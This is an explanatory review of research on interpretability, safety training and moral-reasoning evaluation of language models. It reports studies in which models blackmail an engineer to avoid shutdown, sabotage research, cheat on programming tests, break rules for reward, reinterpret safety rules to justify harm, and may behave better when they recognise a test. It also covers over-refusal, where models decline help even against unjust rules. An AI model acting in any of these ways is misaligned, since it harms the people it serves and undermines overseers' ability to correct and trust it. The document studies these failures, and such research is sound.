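*Loss curvature* is a way to look for memorization in the weights without first identifying a circuit. If researchers shift a trained model's weights by a small amount δ along some direction, the loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,\delta^2,$$

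where κ is the curvature in that direction. A direction that stores a single passage may have a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on everything else. Averaged over a million texts, that is 0.0001. A direction that helps with every text and has a curvature of 1 on each of them averages 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore erase stored passages and leave widely shared computation intact.

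Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited models in this way in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The edited models recited much less of their training data but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. They got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. The researchers conclude that these two tasks depend on narrowly used directions in the weights, which fits the view that models do arithmetic with many partial rules.

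The method separates what a model uses often from what it uses rarely, which isn't quite the same as separating reasoning from memorization. A correct general rule for an uncommon kind of problem would also have low average curvature, so the edit could remove it along with the memorized passages. The damage to arithmetic therefore doesn't show that the models had memorized the answers.

### Predicting orbits without the force law

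A model may also predict well in one task without having learned the principle that would help it with others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't seen, so it wasn't reciting stored orbits. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a small dataset to predict the force on a planet at each point. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to

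$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

so doubling the distance *r* divides the force by four. The model's predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got one that made no physical sense, and they got different formulas from different parts of the data.

Researchers have compared the model to Johannes Kepler, who described the orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law that also applies to other motion. The comparison suggests that training may have done little to make the model represent force, because someone can continue an ellipse from its shape alone. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational force failed to appear even in a GPT-2-sized model trained on 20 billion tokens.

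Vafa and colleagues also propose a general test called an *inductive bias probe*. It fine-tunes the model on many small artificial datasets and checks how the model extends each one to new cases, without looking at activations. For clock addition, a researcher could assign each sum a random label of 0 or 1 for each dataset, then fine-tune the model on a few labeled examples. Since 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 are equal, a model that organizes questions by their sums should give them the same label in every dataset. It should give 3 + 4 and 1 + 1 the same label only about half the time. The second check is necessary because a model that gave every question the same label would pass the first.

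In the board game Othello, models tended to treat different boards the same way when those boards had the same legal next moves. Grouping boards this way is enough to predict a legal next move, but not enough for a task that depends on the pieces themselves. Across the domains tested, models that did better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that relied on the underlying state.

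The probe measures what a model learns easily from a little data, so a model that represents the board could still do poorly if it finds an easier pattern to fit during fine-tuning. The orbit model is also small and was trained only on coordinates, so its failure is weak evidence about a language model trained on physics textbooks. The result does show that a perfect score on new orbits wouldn't be evidence that a model understands gravity.

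### What differs when a rewording flips the answer

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, studied the internal computation of three models whose answers changed after harmless edits to grade-school problems. The edits replaced people's names or turned "$5" into "5 dollars", and they changed the models' answers from right to wrong on 29% to 45% of the problems. The researchers used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer to see which token it would predict there. They then *patched* the activations at the edited words, replacing them with those from the original problem. Finally, they tried to repair the wrong answers by *steering*, which adds the average difference between original and edited activations.

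| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer where predictions differ, flipped problems | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| First layer where predictions differ, other problems | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Wrong answers that patching corrected | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Wrong answers that steering corrected | 16 of 305 | 27 of 222 | 14 of 195 |

In all three models, the effect of the edit appeared about two layers earlier when the answer flipped. The difference the edit made grew from layer to layer on flipped problems but stayed small on the others. Some of that growth is guaranteed, because an answer can't change unless the final predictions differ. The earlier appearance of the effect is more informative, but it predicts little about an individual problem. Given one flipped problem and one other, the best measure identified the flipped one at most 68% of the time,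 compared with 50% for guessing.

Han and colleagues conclude that failures are "localized" in Llama and spread out in the other two models. Steering partly supports this because it worked best on Llama, but even there it corrected only 12% of the failures. The patching result for Qwen is harder to interpret. Restoring the edited words near the bottom of the network should almost recreate the original problem, yet it never restored the right answer. One possible reason is that "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens and so don't line up. Each type of failure also comes from a single model, and Han and colleagues analyzed the final answer rather than the reasoning before it.

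The experiment suggests that, in these small models, the effect of an irrelevant change in wording can persist through the network and alter the answer. It doesn't establish that the models lack a procedure for solving the problems, because the wording could also interfere with a procedure they have.

### How much researchers can explain

Circuit studies usually cover one model, and often only one saved version of it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers often don't know whether a circuit in GPT-2 Small also exists in the next larger model or in a copy trained from a different random start. Even the extracted features can depend on the random start of the extraction program. Biderman and colleagues also object that most of this work describes what a finished model computes without explaining why training produced that computation.

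Larger models are harder to interpret partly because one neuron can take part in several unrelated computations. Researchers try to separate these computations by breaking activations down into features. But the features share limited space, which can create strong connections between features that never occur together, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Such a connection looks like part of a mechanism but is useless or even harmful to the model. Anthropic researchers had a related difficulty when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. In their experiments, they often had to change features far more strongly than the model ever does itself, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

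*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire's evidence includes the finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether this applies to models with secret designs.

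Even if Cammarata is right, researchers couldn't tell whether a model has an ability just from finding that its neurons are readable. Most of the important neurons in Llama's arithmetic were readable, but researchers still needed tests over a stated range to find out how well those neurons worked together. To establish that a model has an ability, they would also have to explain how the neurons combine on inputs that nobody has tried.

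Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, where a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic's team now favors work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

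A model's written reasoning may be becoming less informative to evaluators. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers have made more progress on tools that translate internal activity into text than on full explanations of that activity. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

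## Safety training that lowers a test score and safety training that transfers

Since researchers can't yet read a model's principles from its internal computation, they judge its safety mainly by how it behaves in tests. When a test reveals a fault, the developer may train the model to correct it. If the training examples resemble the test, the score can improve while the model behaves as badly as before in other situations, much like shallow generalization on a benchmark. The test can then no longer detect the fault.

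Suppose an unsafe model takes a harmful action in 22% of a test's scenarios and a safe model never does. The unsafe model has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of completing 50 independent scenarios without a harmful action, so a clean result is very strong evidence of safety. Now suppose narrow training cuts the unsafe model's rate to 1% in these scenarios and changes nothing else. The unsafe model will then produce a clean result about 60% of the time, so a clean result will multiply the odds that a model is safe by only about 1.7.

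Uneven scores may be a sign of narrow training. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test and below 70 in three others, and compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. But some categories may be harder than others. To find out what a model learned from safety training, researchers have to compare training methods on tests that don't resemble the training.

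### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used similar dilemmas to compare training methods. Its three tests are *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model works as an *agent*, using tools such as email to carry out a task, and can advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training.

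| Training scenarios | Replies in the training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Like the tests (30 million tokens) | Refuse the bait | 15% |
| Like the tests (29 million tokens) | Refuse it and discuss the ethics | about 3% |
| Like the tests (85 million tokens) | Refuse it and discuss the ethics | about 1% |
| Users asking for advice | Before a final rewrite | 19% |
| Users asking for advice (3 million tokens) | After the final rewrite | about 1% |

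The first attempt trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests. In these, the assistant never took the chance to misbehave, and usually ignored it and got on with the task, but the training helped surprisingly little. For the next version, the researchers instructed the model to act openly, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, then trained on its replies with the instructions removed. These replies more often explained the model's ethical reasons, and training on them helped much more.

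In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude answers that people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the approval process. Claude has no opportunity for blackmail or sabotage in a conversation like this, but training on 3 million tokens of advice worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots.

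Training on data unlike the test scenarios was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions fell only to 19%. Giving reasons could explain the difference, because a bare refusal is consistent with many rules, including "ignore suspicious emails", and a good explanation rules most of them out. But the rewriting may also have made the replies longer or more cautious, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

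The better evidence of transfer comes from a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did better overall on this assessment than either model trained on honeypots, including the one that had scored nearly the same on the three tests.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those honeypots. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

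The original fault may have been a failure of transfer, since nearly all of the safety data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of these chats. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior on the honeypots improved somewhat faster. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites another case where standard safety training corrected a misaligned model's behavior in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

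### Reciting a constitution and acting on it

A model could also learn to talk about good principles without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether this had happened after training models on documents that Claude had written about its constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large collection of these documents, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

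To check whether the models had only memorized the constitution, the researchers gave them factual questions about it, open-ended questions about their values, and the blackmail test. Models that recalled more facts also did better on the other two, and the researchers concluded that the models had internalized some of the content. This is weak evidence, because the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. Training on more documents could improve recall and behavior separately, which would produce the same correlation.

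Two other results suggest that the models had not fully learned the principles. After the training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A change of name shouldn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, so the model failed an invariance test.

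*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which favors qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

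For another copy, they replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. That copy followed the charter only 13% of the time. Both copies recalled the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. So neither reciting a principle nor endorsing it is good evidence that a model will act on it.

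The 164 assignments, 2% of the total, were the only fine-tuning examples with any information about which motive to follow, because the other 98% fitted both motives equally well. That makes their effect less surprising, but it is still striking that they outweighed 190 million tokens of documents.

The documents produced some transfer. Five of the charter's seven clauses appeared in another set of fine-tuning examples, and two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy not trained on the documents. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the other five clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

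### Why two companies got different results

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a largely negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing AIs that chose the right action when they could have misbehaved. They trained a second copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that did misbehave, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, without any safety training.

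On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy that had read about good AIs scored highest and the one that had read about bad AIs scored lowest, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. In most chat tests, the two copies that had read documents behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read none. On the agent tests, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehavior may draw a model's attention to the subject, whether or not the AI in the document misbehaves.

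Anthropic's largest collections were about the same size as OpenAI's, so the amount of text doesn't explain why the results differed. Anthropic's documents discussed the principles of a particular assistant in many formats, while OpenAI's described AIs in a narrower range of scenarios. But OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the other action, so the presence of reasons can't fully explain the different results.

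Later training probably matters more. Anthropic followed its documents with ordinary chat examples and, in the experiment testing whether the benefits last, with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The benefits survived, but this training pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, so the result doesn't show that the benefits would have survived OpenAI's training on reasoning problems. The models and tests also differed, and nobody has swapped one factor at a time between the two companies' experiments.

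The results also conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's first two copies clearly differed on two chat tests. One was a blackmail scenario, in which the copy trained on text about good AIs behaved better. Anthropic's main evidence for its documents comes from the same kind of scenario.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how documents and later examples together shape what a model learns. They trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. The reason for liking cream cheese was its affordability in one set and its place in American culture in the other. They then trained both copies on the same statements, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper art, transportation and clothes, and the other copy took more pro-American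 political positions.

The documents may also have changed these preferences without any help from the cheese examples. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{examples}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

where each *T* measures how strongly a model shows the value after that training. If the documents change how the model generalizes from the examples, the result should be above zero. It was clearly positive in six of twelve comparisons, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The effect is real in some models but unreliable.

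Li and colleagues got larger effects on agent honeypots. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and trained models on documents discussing it, then on simple chats that showed the desired behavior. Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5%, and Qwen3-32B's from 54% to 7%. Neither the documents nor the chats alone reduced the rates nearly as much. This may help explain OpenAI's result, since its models weren't trained on such chats. Training on chats with written reasoning, but no documents, left the rate at 48% for Qwen2.5-32B and 14% for Qwen3-32B. With enough of those chats, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them.

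The documents gave only limited protection against bad examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the chats with replies that violated the specification, Qwen2.5-32B's rate rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, it rose to 65%. At 20% bad replies, the rate was 67% even with the documents, about the same as before any of this training.

Explanations also helped models apply rules correctly. Li and colleagues started with five rules and added either the reasons behind them or more detailed subrules. Both versions reduced harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm. Adding the reasons reduced the rate of this from 20% to 2%, while adding subrules reduced it only to 12%. Explaining a rule's purpose makes its wording harder to distort, which fits Anthropic's finding that good explanations in the training data made a large difference.

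### Rewarding good conduct

Reinforcement learning can teach a model how to behave without showing it example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's training data with realistic conversations from twelve fields and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

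In the most demanding version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. In one of these tests, the model could pass programming problems only by cheating, and its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The reward seems to have caused the improvements, because when the researchers used the original conversations from twelve fields but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

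A model can look safer by refusing more. This one refused 23.9% of the questions in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and its refusal rate in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at questions that neither model refused.

Sixteen of the 53 tests drew their data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. Real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved better when it recognized a test.

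Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests on different subjects may depend on the same underlying trait. A model that learns honesty from medical conversations may also be honest when programming, which is the kind of transfer the training was meant to produce. The programming test is then out of distribution in its subject, but perhaps not in the trait it requires. However, in their survey of OpenAI's models, the average correlation between safety tests across models was only 0.11, which suggests that shared traits explain only part of the results.

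In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) examined which new settings learned safety carries over to. The experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and tasks in which breaking a stated rule earns more reward than following it. For example, the model may be able to complete more work by making more external requests than it is allowed. One copy was trained only on the reward for work, while another also lost a fixed amount of reward if it broke a rule at any point. In principle, this penalty has to be larger than the most the model could gain by breaking the rules.

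The table compares the two copies. "Safe completion" means finishing the task without breaking a rule.

| Setting | With the penalty, compared with reward alone |
|---|---|
| Limits on external requests, as in training | Safe completion 91.7%, against 25.0% |
| Limits in new wording, or separate limits for each account | Fewer profitable violations |
| Evidence rules that change during the task | Safe completion 89.1%, against 53.1% |
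| An approval that creates new duties | Safe completion 62.5%, against 27.1% |
| Changing evidence rules and changing permissions together | Safe completion 10.9 points higher |
| Resource limits, after training only on honest reporting | Profitable violations 27.4%, against 45.2% |

Shen also ran a contrast test that gave the model permission to use more resources for the same work. The copy trained with the penalty used the extra allowance within the rules in 93.8% of its attempts. Its behavior therefore depended on what the rules allowed, and it had not simply learned to avoid external requests.

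These comparisons can overstate what the penalty taught, because training on reward alone made the other copy worse at following rules. Before either kind of training, the model safely completed 72.9% of the tasks in the first row. The penalty raised that figure by about 19 points, which is much less than the 67-point gap between the two trained copies. The penalty was also less effective on models that had already learned to break rules, where it removed only some of the violations.

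Results from one setting may not predict even the direction of the effect in another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that greater size and capability protected models from learning harmful behavior in one training environment but made them exploit another more. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would learn harmful behavior. The exception was a measure of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, and it predicted harmful behavior only where that behavior was close to flattery.

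### How harmful behavior spreads

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can also make it behave badly in others, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original discovery in 2025, when researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models rewarded for giving risky advice misbehaved at close to the highest rate the tests could measure, on both similar and unrelated questions.

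Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that harmful behavior spreads through ordinary generalization from the training data. Another explanation is that the model takes on a generally evil character. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations for the training prompts and for 822 other prompts. They measured each other prompt's distance from the training data as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activations and the average activations for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and had GPT-5.4 rate its answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

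The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed order. For the models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. These figures may overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. In the fourth, the insecure code data, they weren't, and the pattern still held.

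When the researchers changed only the format of the training data, turning harmful advice into code or insecure code into advice, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 52.5%. Models that they simply instructed to act evil showed no consistent relationship with distance. This is good evidence against the idea that a model learns a single evil character that appears everywhere. It doesn't rule out a character that appears only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results.

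Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers on a standard set of questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were harmful. A model can therefore get a perfect score on a standard test and still misbehave on prompts that are closer to its harmful training data.

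Further safety training can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Its rate of harmful answers to the standard questions fell to about 0.1%. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the code data, the rate was 0.41%. That is still low, but the original model gave no harmful answers under the same instruction.

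Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model has less reason to misbehave without the instruction. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked their name without any such instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never answered Hitler. With the original instruction, they gave that answer almost every time. Some also gave it when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", so they were responding to the familiar words even though the sentence had the opposite meaning. The results varied widely between training runs.

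## Tests of moral judgment, and models that recognize a test

A model can do the right thing for a bad reason, such as recognizing a familiar phrase, and its behavior may then change when the phrase does. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Co-author Joshua May doesn't think current models have moral competence but thinks future ones might, according to the university news site UAB Reporter (2026).

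Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance mainly helps evaluators avoid underrating a model that fails, while this distinction helps them avoid overrating a model that succeeds.

### The facsimile problem

The roadmap's central difficulty is the *facsimile problem*. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, evaluators struggle to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The standard dilemmas are short, few and often discussed, so a model is especially likely to have memorized them along with the usual answers, though UAB Reporter exaggerates when it says that models have essentially memorized the entire internet.

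The roadmap therefore recommends adversarial questions that a model is unlikely to have seen and that invite a stock answer. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains that this resembles incest but has different ethical implications. The child will be a genetic half-sibling of the man who raises it, but no relatives have sex and the biological parents aren't related. A model that objects to inbreeding here is responding to the case's resemblance to incest.

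A model could also get this question right by approving of anything that happens in a clinic. To rule that out, the roadmap proposes changing details of each case, some morally relevant and others not. Suppose in the original case the son is infertile, and he, his wife and his father all freely agree to the donation. An evaluator might then try these changes.

| Change | Should the moral assessment change? |
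|---|---|
| The donation takes place in spring instead of summer | No |
| The question is multiple-choice instead of open-ended | No |
| The wife believes that the donor is a stranger | Yes, because she hasn't agreed to what is happening |
| The father threatens to disinherit his son if the couple refuse | Yes, because they are no longer choosing freely |

The second row describes a known weakness. The roadmap cites research in which models gave different, even opposite, answers to the same question when its format changed.

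Some people will object even to the original case, perhaps because of the strain it could put on the family. The evaluator should therefore check whether the right facts change the model's assessment, not just whether it approves. This also makes the test less dependent on one culture's values, though not independent of them, and the roadmap suggests that different cultures may need separate tests. The details also have to keep changing, because later models could be trained on the sperm donation case, which appeared in *Nature*.

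### Finding the facts that matter

Most moral tests tell the model which facts are important. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 studies of models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025, but included no experiments or human comparisons of its own. Of these studies, 66 used fixed sets of cases, and 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinion of a crowd. By its count, only one study gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the morally relevant facts, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict.

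Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested the missing step. In their first experiment, six models and a group of people without philosophical training analyzed 12 published cases. They listed the morally relevant facts, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the analyses in pairs. From these comparisons, the researchers gave each respondent a score β, which predicts how often judges will prefer respondent *i* to respondent *j*:

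$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

The human group's score is 0 by definition. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant facts, so judges preferred its answers to the human ones about 58% of the time. None of the models did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 cases from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded words, placed the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying the relevant facts fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means judges preferred it to the human group about 41% of the time instead of 53%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well.

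These cases were new but also noisier, so the experiment can't show whether the models did worse because of the noise or because they hadn't seen the cases before. The human standard was also unusually high, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case. The judges rated the philosophers no higher than the other people. Philosophers may have no special skill at such cases, or ordinary judges may not recognize it.

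A larger study had more favorable results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant facts in 1,000 short cases. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an unrelated chat. The number of facts listed often changed, but their content, compared using embeddings, stayed much the same. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that these additions badly disrupted a model with only half a billion parameters, so the test can detect at least gross failures.

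The new study may still be easier than the 2025 experiment, which deliberately removed moral vocabulary. GPT-5.4 wrote the new cases, and the researchers used a dictionary of moral vocabulary to select those with the clearest moral content. A model could find the important sentence by looking for words like "betrayed", even in a case that includes a paragraph about the weather. The new study is also an invariance test with no matching contrast test, so it wouldn't catch a model that kept the same list after a relevant fact changed.

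A model can also list the right facts and still let irrelevant text influence its verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short emotional stories before choices with one clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the better option by more than 30% on average. But neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too, so this small model may simply have lost track of the question. The models also had to answer within three tokens, which left no room for reasoning. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed few significant effects when it judged other people's behavior.

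A model's score on moral reasoning also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. MoReBench is a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should cover. GPT-5.4 and two other leading models scored about 70% on these checklists when they wrote open-ended analyses. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, instead asked models to write checklists for the dilemmas, as the philosophers had. The leading models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, which suggests that the open-ended analyses had understated what the models knew.

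However, checklists by Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86%, while its open-ended analyses scored only 54%. Either Mistral is nearly as good as GPT-5.4 at identifying what matters in a dilemma, or any long list of standard moral considerations will include most of what a philosopher would write. If the second is true, the high scores don't solve the facsimile problem.

### Refusing without judging the rule

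A request to get around a rule calls for moral judgment, because some rules don't deserve obedience. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested models on 1,290 such requests. The rule was just and properly applied in some of them, while in the others it was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was unfairly applied or had a justified exception. For example, a user might want to get around a housing policy that discriminates by family status. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the requests, and automated checks removed those in which the injustice was debatable.

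The table shows how often the models gave usable help. "Defective" covers every case where the user had a good reason not to follow the rule.

| | Defective rule | Just rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 model configurations | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| All configurations, excluding requests for potentially dangerous knowledge | 40.4% | about 7% |
| Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |

Overall, the models were about six times as likely to help with a request involving a defective rule as with one involving a just rule, so they were somewhat sensitive to whether a rule deserved obedience. They still refused three quarters of the requests involving defective rules. Grok 4 helped more often because it was more permissive in general, and it was only 1.7 times as likely to help when the rule was defective as when it was just. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with only 8% to 11% of the requests involving defective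 rules.

The term "blind refusal" doesn't fit all of these responses. In 56.5% of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience and then declined anyway. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified the responses tended to label them as containing such discussion when human reviewers didn't. But many models apparently recognized the problem with the rule and didn't act on it, like the dispatcher model that recited its charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

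Some refusals may also have been reasonable. The model has only the user's side of the story, and breaking even an unjust rule can get the user into trouble. The classifier labeled about 70% of the unhelpful responses as mentioning some harm apart from breaking the rule, though Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high.

### People also reason from stock cases

People learn morality partly from familiar examples, and irrelevant circumstances influence their behavior too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. If we consider people morally competent when they compare a new problem with familiar ones, it seems unfair to deny a model competence for doing the same.

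This is a good objection to treating any reliance on stock cases as proof of incompetence. But someone who plans to give a model real responsibilities needs to predict what it will do in untested cases. Lazar points out that institutions and other people keep human inconsistency in check, and that AI systems may need some equivalent. Lazar also argues that if a model's judgments don't fit together, its conduct in familiar cases is a poor guide to its conduct in new ones.

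One experiment that Lazar describes measures how coherent a model's preferences are. The researchers wrote 100 series of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before. A series might run from saving one life to saving 100. They then asked models to choose between each statement and an unrelated alternative, such as protecting a forest. A model with coherent preferences should choose "save 50 lives" over the forest at least as often as it chooses "save 10 lives".

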